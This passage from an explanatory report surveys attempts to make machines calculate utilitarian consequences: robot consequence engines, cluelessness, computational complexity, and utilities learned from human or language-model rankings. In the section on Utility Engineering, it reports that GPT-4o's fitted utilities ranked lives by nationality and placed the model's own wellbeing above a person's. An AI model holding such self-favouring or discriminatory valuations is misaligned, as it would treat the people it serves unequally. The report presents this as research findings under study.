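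### Looking for pleasure and pain in blogs

The computer scientists Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki tried to learn about the consequences of acts from what people write. In 2005 they proposed searching the web to find out how people usually judge an act. In *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felicific Calculus* (2013), they linked this idea to Bentham's dimensions. They suggested, for example, estimating intensity from adverbs and duration from data on how long acts usually last. They wrote only "Body Count Algorithm???" for extent, the number of people affected.

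The tested part takes a phrase such as "cut finger" and searches Japanese blogs for sentences about what follows from it, such as "after cutting finger...". It then counts words for emotions like joy and fear, and for social reactions like praise and punishment. A third list covers the instincts that might have led to the act. In the illustration for "cut finger", 55 emotional words are negative and 4 are positive, while 12 social words are positive and 5 are negative.

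The researchers tested the program on 127 phrases, from killing a man to drinking coffee, and compared its top category on each list with human judgments. Between 70% and 75% of its answers were right (precision), but it found only 31% to 46% of the right answers (recall).

Unlike JEREMY, Rzepka and Araki's program doesn't have to ask its user how an act would feel. But it counts how often people mention a feeling, not how strong the feeling is. If 55 bloggers complain about a cut finger and 55 mourn a friend, the totals are the same. People are also more likely to write about unusual experiences than ordinary ones. Rzepka and Araki left for future work the step of combining the outputs into a single utility, so the program never calculated a sum as Bentham's method does. Later systems learn from people's judgments about whole situations instead of counting words.

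Majot and Yampolskiy, in *AI safety engineering through introduction of self-reference into felicific calculus*, suggest giving a machine its own artificial pain, pleasure and empathy to make the calculations easier. This might give the machine an internal unit, but not one that matches human pleasure. For example, the machine could record a burnt hand as −5 and a broken promise as −3, but its designers would still have to ask people whether that ratio was right.

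### Robots that predict harm

Researchers implemented very few of these ideas on a physical robot. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two cases in which robots had been given even limited moral principles. One was the Andersons' Nao, and the other was a robot that the engineer Alan Winfield had built with two colleagues.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, equipped a small wheeled robot with a *consequence engine*, a simulator that predicts what will happen to the robot and to others nearby after each possible action. In their example, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole, and each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

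| Robot's act | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Turn right and bump into the person | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The totals are this report's addition, because the robot's rule does not add the scores. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses the act that is safest for itself. Otherwise it chooses the act that is least dangerous for the person. In this case, the robot should turn right whether it follows the rule or compares the totals. If the collision scored 6 for each of them, its total would be 12 and a robot that compared totals would stand still, but the rule would still send the robot into the collision. The collision seems the better choice if robots feel nothing, because a utilitarian would then have no reason to count the robot's score, apart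 from the cost of repairs.

In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield calls the robot's ethics consequentialist. He thinks this kind is easier to build than ethics based on duties or virtues because a simulator can estimate consequences. The experiment made consequences about as easy to estimate as possible. A marked area represented the hole, and another robot represented the person. The researchers gave the ethical robot the hole's position, cameras tracked both robots, and the simulator ran on a laptop.

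The robot updated its predictions every half second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in that interval it could look 10 seconds ahead for each of 30 different acts. To let the robot choose among so many acts, the researchers replaced the simple scores with a formula that drew it towards its destination and, more strongly, towards anyone in danger.

When the robot was alone, it always avoided the hole. When another robot was heading for the hole, the first robot always left its route, drove close enough to make the other turn away, and then continued to its destination.

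The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at once. Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) reports 33 runs. The rescuing robot saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It had time to save at least one, but it often started towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither. The researchers had left out a rule for choosing between them because they thought ethicists should write it.

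A utilitarian would not need a special rule to commit to saving one robot instead of switching between them. If each fall counts as 10, saving either robot leaves a total danger of 10, while saving neither leaves 20. The rescuing robot did not remember its earlier choice, and small changes in position could reverse that choice from one half second to the next. It needed to compare whole plans, including the time lost by turning back.

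Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, consider making the robot stick to its first decision, but call this "just as bad". That seems too harsh for an arena where committing early would probably have saved one robot each time. It could be disastrous somewhere less predictable, though. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson suggests that a machine with two closely matched duties could pick one when time runs out.

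A later study, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), applied the method to a humanoid robot. In four experiments, the robot protected a second humanoid that stood in for a person. In related work, a robot predicted when a player was about to press the wrong button and waved its arms to point out the right one. Changing one line of code made the same robot competitive or aggressive.

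## Can the consequences of an act be worked out at all?

Winfield's robot could look ten seconds ahead in an arena with one hole in it, but a utilitarian has to count every effect of an act on everyone, for as long as the effects last. People don't know enough to predict most of these effects, and even someone who did might not have time to add them up. Both problems arise whether utility means pleasure, satisfied preferences or anything else that depends on what happens, so in this section "utility" covers all of these.

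### Do the effects of an act fade?

In 1903 G. E. Moore thought judgments of right and wrong could be probable only if an act's distant effects were unlikely to reverse a clear difference in its immediate ones. He suggested that such a reversal might be unlikely because, over time, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whatever the person did. Eventually the act makes only small differences, spread over a wide area. In 1973 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the point more confidently, comparing remote effects to "the furthermost ripples on a pond".

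Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that the effects of an act don't fade. If someone stops to help an old lady across the road, both of them reach every later point on their journeys at a different time, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child and the child's descendants do is partly a result of helping the old lady. The number of people affected grows with each generation.

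In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman based an objection to consequentialism on such chains. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarizes his argument. Acts that change who will exist usually have vast and unknowable effects. Many of the most important acts change who will exist, and a great many trivial acts help to cause them. The foreseeable consequences are therefore "a drop in the ocean". Lenman concludes that if only consequences matter, people have almost no basis for deciding how to act.

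Good and bad surprises cancel out only partly. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1 point and leads to 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The average of these effects will be close to zero, but their total will typically be about 80 points above or below zero. The point for helping makes a difference only if the total is exactly zero, which happens 0.8% of the time. Helping therefore turns out better 50.4% of the time, and with more unforeseen effects the figure would be even closer to 50%. Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident which of two acts will actually have the better consequences.

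### When ignorance cancels out

Greaves thinks people can still choose by comparing expected consequences instead of actual ones. Helping the old lady might somehow lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. Suppose a dictator would subtract a million points and the chance is one in a billion either way. Each act then loses 0.001 expected points, and helping is still better by 1 point.

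This works only if the two chances are almost exactly equal. If helping raised the chance of a dictator by one in a million, the expected loss would be a full point, which would cancel the benefit.

Lenman objects that the argument relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can lead to contradictory probabilities. If someone is about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf, the probability that it is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a quarter if they are "red", "blue", "green" and "some other colour".

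Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. People rightly give heads a probability of a half when they know nothing about a coin, and the usual way of interpreting medical trials also starts from some form of indifference. She admits that nobody knows how to state the correct restriction, but thinks the principle clearly applies to the old lady's case because the competing stories are exact mirror images. This seems right, although the discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between such cases and harder ones fails.

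The harder cases are those in which the available evidence about distant effects points both ways. Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. The usual estimate of its value counts the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving a child also adds a person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and that person may have children. Parents may also choose to have fewer children when fewer die. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight.

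Greaves considers representing such uncertainty with a range of probabilities. Suppose a donation gives a child 60 years of life, and the side effects are worth anything from −100 to +100 years, depending on which reasonable set of probabilities one uses. The expected value of donating is then between −40 and +160 years. One possible rule permits an act unless another act is better on every reasonable set of probabilities, so it permits both donating and keeping the money. A stricter rule permits an act only if no other act is better on any reasonable set, so it forbids both. A sceptic would say that donors should settle on one set of probabilities, and Greaves allows that this may be correct.

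*Clues for Consequentialists* is more optimistic, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though people are ignorant of most distant effects. This is a good reason to trust policies with a long record. Researchers could compare districts that received bednets with similar ones that did not, and follow both for decades. They could learn something about the effects on family size and public health care, but not about effects several centuries later.

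### How quickly the options multiply

Suppose ignorance were no problem, and Fay could ask an oracle for the total utility of anything her town might do. If the town could afford only one of 30 possible projects, she would ask 30 questions and choose the best. But if it could afford any combination of them, she would have to ask about every combination, because one project can change the value of another. A new car park and a new bus lane, for example, might each be worth having alone but be nearly useless together, because each takes customers from the other. Thirty projects have 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion, including doing nothing.

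| What varies | Possibilities | If *n* = 10 | If *n* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which one of *n* acts to do | n | 10 | 30 |
| Which combination of *n* acts to do | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 1.07 billion |
| What *n* people do, with 3 options each | 3ⁿ | 59,049 | 206 trillion |
| Which of 10 acts to do at each of *n* steps | 10ⁿ | 10 billion | 10³⁰ |
| The order in which to do *n* acts | n! | 3.6 million | 2.7 × 10³² |

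An oracle that answered a million questions a second would check Fay's combinations in about 18 minutes. With 60 projects, it would need more than 36,000 years. Winfield's robot compared 30 acts over ten seconds. If it had planned a new act for each half second, it would have had 30²⁰ plans to compare, about 3.5 × 10²⁹.

If there is no limit on how the projects can affect each other, Fay has to ask about every combination, because any she hasn't asked about might be the best. In practice there are usually patterns she can use. For example, most pairs of projects have little to do with each other, so Fay could consider them separately.

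### What NP-hard means

A problem can be easy even when it has a huge number of possible answers. Thirty names can go in 2.7 × 10³² orders, yet a computer can alphabetise them instantly without trying every order. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, and the class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time.

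Suppose the utilities of Fay's projects add up, but she has a budget of £50 million. The question of whether she can get at least 500 points for that money is in NP, because she can check any proposed list of projects by adding up the costs and the points. Finding a list that meets both limits may be much harder.

A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Fay's budget problem is NP-hard. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists, which would mean that P and NP are different. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives two reasons for this belief, neither of which is a proof: many people have tried to find such an algorithm and failed, and a single success would make every problem in NP easy.

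NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. If every project costs a whole number of millions, a computer can solve Fay's problem in a fraction of a second, even with a thousand projects. It works out the best total for each budget from £1 million to £50 million, updating these 50 figures one project at a time. The problem becomes hard when there are many projects and their costs are long, irregular numbers.

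### Complexity results about ethics

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, was one of the first to apply complexity analysis to moral theories. He defined the conditions an act must meet under hedonism, consequentialism and deontology (the view that acts are right if they follow certain rules or duties), then analysed how long it would take to check them. Hedonism, which he treated separately from consequentialism, was the least complex. Stenseke and Balkenius report in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that the other two were equally complex and that both needed exponential time in the worst case.

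In 2020, Felix Lindner and two colleagues analysed how hard it is to compute whether a plan of action is morally permissible. Under two kinds of deontology, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Under utilitarianism, the question is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Such problems are at least as hard as anything in NP.

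The two results conflict mainly because they formalise the theories differently. One can check a 20-step plan against a rule that forbids lying by looking at each step, whereas a utilitarian has to know whether some other plan would turn out better. But a rule against causing harm also requires predictions, and Lindner and colleagues found that principles of this kind were hard to check too. Deontology is easy to compute only when the rules are already written and refer only to the acts themselves.

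Other theorems concern methods that a utilitarian machine might use, including both of the main ones in the Utilibot's design. They show how much depends on the details of the problem:

| Problem | Result | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Find the exact probability of an outcome in a Bayesian network | NP-hard | The causes can be connected in any pattern |
| Find the best plan for a fixed number of steps without seeing everything relevant | PSPACE-complete | The best act depends on everything observed so far |
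| Do the same with no limit on the number of steps | Undecidable | No algorithm can answer correctly in every case |

The first problem is easy if the causes form a chain, with each variable depending only on the one before. The second is much easier if the robot can see everything and has only a few states to consider. The Utilibot could then quickly solve its equation for the value of each state. But 30 yes-or-no facts about a household give about a billion states, and the robot could not directly see whether its user felt dizzy.

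A company trying to maximise its profits would face the same problems with the same networks and plans, so these results are not peculiar to ethics. The results show that, if P and NP are different, no machine can efficiently find the best act in every case, but they do not show that any particular decision is too hard. A household robot with four possible acts, for example, has only 15 combinations to consider if it must do at least one of them.

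### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP are different, NP-hard problems might not need exponential time. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would not be efficient in the usual sense, but at n = 10,000 it would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while one that took 2^(n/10) steps would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the conjecture that no such improvement is possible for a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have the value specified for it. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* above zero.

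In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved the hypothesis false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a simpler proof the following month.

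Until October, someone who could translate 3-SAT into a moral problem without making it much larger could conclude that the moral problem also took exponential time. That conclusion now needs other support. The results in the table still hold, because none of them assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. P versus NP remains open, but the many failed attempts to solve NP-hard problems efficiently are now weaker evidence that P ≠ NP, since people had trusted the hypothesis partly for similar reasons.

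In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that a result derived from the hypothesis may still be true. The new algorithm also does not speed up Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers that add up to an exact target, which resembles Fay's budget problem. Translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables, so the best known algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

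The discovery makes no practical difference to a machine either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Breadth against depth

A person or machine with limited time has to decide what to leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe this as a choice between breadth and depth. Breadth, *b*, is the number of people or groups that the agent distinguishes plus the number of interactions between them. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead that the agent considers. They propose a simple formula for the cost of a decision:

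cost = αb + βbHᵖ

Here α and β are the amounts of computation needed to describe and simulate the situation, and *p* (at least 1) determines how quickly the computation grows as the agent looks further ahead. Suppose α and β are 1, *p* is 2 and the agent can perform 1,000 units of computation. With a breadth of 20 it can look 7 steps ahead, since 20 + 20 × 49 = 1,000. With a breadth of 100 it can look only 3 steps ahead. The formula leaves out the computation needed to search through different plans, which can grow exponentially, so the real trade-off may be much steeper.

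The example is a small online community with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or sanction the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but also cause resentment, whose effects appear later. The table shows the total welfare under each policy, depending on how many steps ahead the moderator looks.

| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists | Sanction connector too |
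|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead chooses the harsher policy, which is worse by about 0.32 in the long run. Too little breadth can lead to the same mistake, because a moderator who treats the extremists and the connector as a single group cannot sanction the extremists alone.

The numbers come from an invented model whose workings the moderator knows exactly, so they show that such mistakes are possible but not how common they are. The model also gives less weight to welfare at each later step. If the weight fell by 10% per step, an effect 100 steps away would count for about 0.003% of its size. Distant effects therefore fade, as Smart thought they did, but only because Kanwal and colleagues chose to discount them. A utilitarian who counts future people equally would need some other reason to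 ignore what happens to them.

### A standard instead of a procedure

The main utilitarian reply to all these difficulties, which Cloos gave for the Utilibot, is that utility is a standard of rightness and not a decision procedure. The best procedure may not refer to the standard at all. If a surgeon would lose patients by stopping to calculate, then stopping to calculate is wrong by the utilitarian standard.

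One reply to Lenman is to deny his assumption that an adequate moral theory must be able to guide people. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that the question of what matters comes before whether anyone can keep track of it. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. Even if people could not rule out that they were dreaming, there might still be a world outside their minds. Similarly, one act may have better consequences than another even if nobody can know which.

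Greaves adds that the problem affects every plausible moral theory, since all of them give some weight to consequences. That is true, but it affects some theories more than others. A utilitarian thinks a promise matters only because of its effects, while someone who also thinks promises matter in themselves can keep one without knowing what will happen in the twenty-second century.

On this reply, people may rarely know which acts are right. They still need a way to decide what to do, and a utilitarian has to choose it by its consequences, which are also hard to predict. Expected consequences and statistical evidence about patterns of action can help, but neither is enough when the evidence about distant effects conflicts. A rule about giving to bednet charities, for example, raises the same questions about population as a single donation.

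The distinction is more useful against the problem of computation, because people can calculate a rule once and reuse it many times. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this in a simulation with ten situations, in which each possible act had a fixed value between −40 and +40. One program tried every act in a situation, then searched its records for the best one whenever the situation came up again. A second program stored the best act as a rule and achieved the same results with a twentieth of the computation. But the programs could try every act without causing a disaster, and the values never changed. A person who learned which promises to break by trying every option would harm people, and the resulting rules might already be out of date.

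### Settling for nearly the best

Another reply is that people don't need the best act if they can find one that is nearly as good. For some NP-hard problems, an efficient algorithm can guarantee this. Suppose Fay has £10 million and three possible projects:

| | Cost (£ million) | Utility | Utility per £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 6 | 66 | 11 |
| Playground | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Clinic | 5 | 50 | 10 |

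If she starts with the best value for money, she builds the library, has £4 million left and can't afford anything else. Her total is 66, whereas the playground and clinic together would give 100. This method always gives at least half the best possible total if she switches to the single most useful affordable project whenever that project alone would give a higher total. Slower but still efficient algorithms can guarantee her 99% of the best possible total.

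The percentages are meaningful only if the scale's zero point is not arbitrary. If Fay added 1,000 points to every outcome, her choice would score 1,066 out of a possible 1,100, or 97% instead of 66%, although nothing about the town would have changed. She can avoid this by scoring each outcome relative to what would happen if she built nothing.

Not every problem allows such a guarantee. Approximating probabilities in an unrestricted Bayesian network is also NP-hard. Another difficult problem is like that of a few nurses who must choose which of many patients to check, when the patients' conditions change even while nobody is watching. Even determining whether any schedule would do some good is PSPACE-hard in the general form of this problem. An efficient algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best result would answer that question, so almost certainly none exists.

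Utilitarians can accept approximate answers more easily than someone who thinks certain acts are absolutely forbidden, because a slightly lower total makes an act only slightly worse. But the guarantee applies only to the utilities that Fay enters. If few people would use the clinic, so that it would really be worth 10 points, a plan with 99% of the highest total on paper could still be poor for the town.

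## Can a machine learn a utility function from human judgments?

Fay had to enter a utility for every project, and JEREMY's users had to rate every act. A program can instead learn utilities from a large set of human judgments, then score situations that nobody has rated. In this section, utility means a number fitted to rankings or choices, usually made by people but in some studies by language models.

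### Learning from ranked pairs

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that tests how well language models predict moral judgments. One of its five parts is about utilitarianism. Online workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it, taking the viewpoint of a typical American. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers removed those that caused substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000. In one pair, eating a sweet-looking apple that turns out to be sour ranks above eating a sweet-looking Tide Pod, a capsule of laundry detergent.

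The model reads one scenario at a time and gives it a score, U. The difference between two scores determines the probability of the ranking:

P(s₁ ranks above s₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(s₁) − U(s₂)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The training penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the workers' ranking. Training adjusts the model's scores to reduce this penalty.

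Suppose the model starts by scoring the apple 0.5 and the detergent 1. The difference is −0.5, so the probability of the correct ranking is 38% and the penalty is 0.97. After some training, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which raises the difference to 2 and the probability to 88%, and lowers the penalty to 0.13. Each adjustment changes the network that produces all the scores, so the model also learns to score new scenarios.

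The best model in 2020 ranked 81.9% of ordinary test pairs correctly, and 67.4% of a harder set chosen to remove superficial clues. Guessing would get 50%. Some of the scores were absurd. One model scored winning $101,000 (14.9) lower than winning $100,000 (15.2), and gave different scores to a half-full cup (0.2) and a half-empty one (−1.7). Today's models are far more capable, but no model can extract information from the rankings that they do not contain.

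### What the rankings leave open

Adding 100 to every score leaves the differences between scores the same, so the rankings don't determine where zero falls. A negative score such as −1.7 therefore doesn't mean that an experience is worse than no experience.

The size of the differences in utility is also uncertain, because the ETHICS workers ranked scenarios without gambles, and such rankings determine only their order. Hendrycks and colleagues write that utilities are defined "up to a positive affine transformation", meaning that only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, but this is true of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are derived from preferences over gambles.

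The formula turns agreement about which event is more pleasant into distance between scores, but that distance does not measure how much more pleasant the event is. Almost everyone would rather find £11 than £10, so the formula puts these two events far apart, although the extra pound adds very little pleasure. If people divide evenly between opera and football, the two get the same score, even if everybody loves one and hates the other. The researchers also removed most of the information about disagreement when they discarded disputed pairs. If the model already ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its scores reduces the penalty (from 0.13 to 0.02 for the apple and the detergent) without changing any ranking.

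Each ranking compares two things that might happen to the same typical person. Nobody judged whether losing a job would be worse for Ann than for Bob, and the model gives a sentence the same score whoever it is about. Adding up scores for Ann and Bob would therefore assume that they feel things equally strongly.

### Reward models

AI companies train chatbots with *reward models*, which learn from people's choices between two answers to the same question, usually with the same formula as the ETHICS utilitarianism task. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) calls this method preference modelling and treats the ETHICS utilitarianism task as an example of it. On that task, preference modelling did significantly better than imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce good examples. The two methods did about equally well on the ETHICS tasks with yes-or-no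 labels.

Reward models therefore share the limits of ranked pairs. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer answer A, each gaining 1 more unit of utility from it than from B, and 40 people strongly prefer B, each gaining 3 more units from it than from A. The training data record only that 60% chose A, so the reward model in effect counts votes and scores A higher by about 0.4. A utilitarian would choose B, because its supporters would gain 120 units in total, compared with 60 for A's.

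The zero point of the scores can even differ from one question to the next. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a medical question changes none of the comparisons anyone made, so the scores cannot show whether a good medical answer does more good than a good recipe. People also usually judge an answer by reading it, before they could know how following it would affect their lives.

### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

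Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, warn against confusing a reward model with a language model's own values. To look for those values, they asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers used 500 outcomes in all and asked about each pair 20 times, 10 times in each order.

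They then gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.5, the kayak has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the fall in poverty 93% of the time.

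Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit by predicting choices they had not used to estimate the utilities. They report that the predictions were right for 92.0% of the choices made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Predictions from utilities fitted to coin tosses were right 50.3% of the time. The fit was generally better for models that did better on a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options were circular, meaning that the model chose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*.

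More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

The result that attracted most attention concerned the value of lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives:

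U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose two countries have the same *a* of 1, but *b* is 2.3 for the first and 0 for the second. One life in the first country then has the same utility as ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued Japanese lives over American lives at roughly this rate. The same method implied that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny ranking people by country.

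An exchange rate does not depend on the unit of utility, since it only requires two amounts to be equally good. But it is sensitive to errors. If the gap in *b* is 2.8 instead of 2.3, the rate rises from 10 to about 16.

The logarithm is not utilitarian either, because going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. If the model ranked gambles by expected utility, it would rank saving 10 people for certain equally with an even chance of saving 1 or 100, although the gamble would save 50.5 people on average.

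### Forced choices

One objection is that the models had no way to call two outcomes equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a five-point scale with a neutral middle option to a four-point scale without one. The models scored lives in different countries more uniformly on the five-point scale, while the four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries much like the one in *Utility Engineering*.

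Mazeika and colleagues had tried to allow for indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money if the amount was $10,000 and the car if it was $1,000. The researchers interpret constant "A" answers as indifference and average over both orders, which turns these answers into a 50–50 split. This improved the predictions considerably across many models. Averaging works for a model that always picks the same letter, but it does not help if a model forced to choose settles on one country for a trivial reason.

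They also acknowledge that each model may assume a different starting point, which makes it harder to compare utilities between models. For instance, a model that already assumes cancer has been cured would assign little utility to the news that it has been.

### How consistent are the choices?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and never less than 88.9%, but the choices were hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that other researchers tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. It also reports that a study of models' actual choices found only moderate coherence.

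In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. They had models choose between each version and the same 30 other statements. If a model's values are coherent, it should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this condition at every step. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, reached 80.1%.

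When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, since GPT-5.4-Mini did better than GPT-5.4. But reasoning before answering improved coherence in all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Coherence was lowest for religion and personal freedom.

These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Each sequence has six steps and fails if any step goes down, even slightly. If the steps were independent, an error rate of about 8% per step would be enough to lower the pass rate to 59.5%. A utility function can therefore predict most of a model's choices even when many of its sequences contain a mistake. The choice of standard matters in other tests too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards to test whether models rank seven moral principles in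 a single order. A model that follows the order 70% of the time would meet the weaker standard of 50% but not the stricter one of 90%.

Random mistakes would average out over many questions, but some of the inconsistencies are systematic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a condition that the logistic formula implies. If a model chooses *x* over *y* 60% of the time and *y* over *z* 80% of the time, it should choose *x* over *z* at least 80% of the time. Nearly every combination of model and dataset violated this condition by more than chance would explain.

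That is strong evidence against a single score with the same noise for every outcome. The paper also applies the condition to Thurstone's model, the kind Mazeika and colleagues used, but their version need not satisfy it because each outcome has its own variance. For example, if three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 8.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the probability of preferring the first to the second is 63%, the second to the third 99%, and the first to the third 75%. These probabilities break the condition even though each outcome has a single average utility.

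A utilitarian sum also needs consistent amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of what a person wanted and asked for values in dollars. Suppose a model estimates that Dora would pay up to $300 for one hotel room and $220 for another, and both cost $200. The first room is then worth $80 more to her. If the researchers ask how much the first room's price could rise before she had no preference between the two, the answer should also be $80.

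No single set of dollar values fitted the average answers of any of the six models. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers. The study did not test people, who also give inconsistent answers when asked for their utilities in different ways. But if language models supply the numbers for a utilitarian calculation, the result may depend on the phrasing of the questions.

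### Predicting, endorsing and calculating

Three things a model can do are easily confused: predicting people's judgments, giving the answer a utilitarian would give, and working out which act produces the most utility.

The ETHICS task tests only the first, and only for judgments about how pleasant something is. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave one of their models a trolley problem, it scored pulling a lever to kill one person instead of three at −4.6 and doing nothing at −7.9. They call this consistent with utilitarianism. But they had trained the model on how pleasant each scenario was for the person in it, so the scores might reflect how the person at the lever would feel. The same model scored everyone on Earth dying higher than having a severe car accident, so it was clearly not adding up deaths.

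Models can also become more willing to endorse utilitarian answers without becoming more sensitive to consequences. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable it was to harm one person to benefit others, both alone and in discussions between two or three copies of the same model. When the harm was direct and personal, the groups rated it as more acceptable than single copies did. Human groups shift in the same direction because they become more sensitive to outcomes, but the models seemed to give less weight to moral rules or to become more impartial, depending on the model.

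Telling a model to reason as a utilitarian does not guarantee a calculation either. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three fairly small models several versions of the same moral question within one ethical theory, then translated the answers into formal logic. The share of pairs of answers that contradicted each other ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

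To calculate utility, a system has to work out the expected total for each act. JEREMY did the addition but could not predict anyone's judgment. A learned model could supply some of the inputs, but if it goes straight from a description to a verdict, the verdict is not evidence that it calculated utility.

### The case for learned scores

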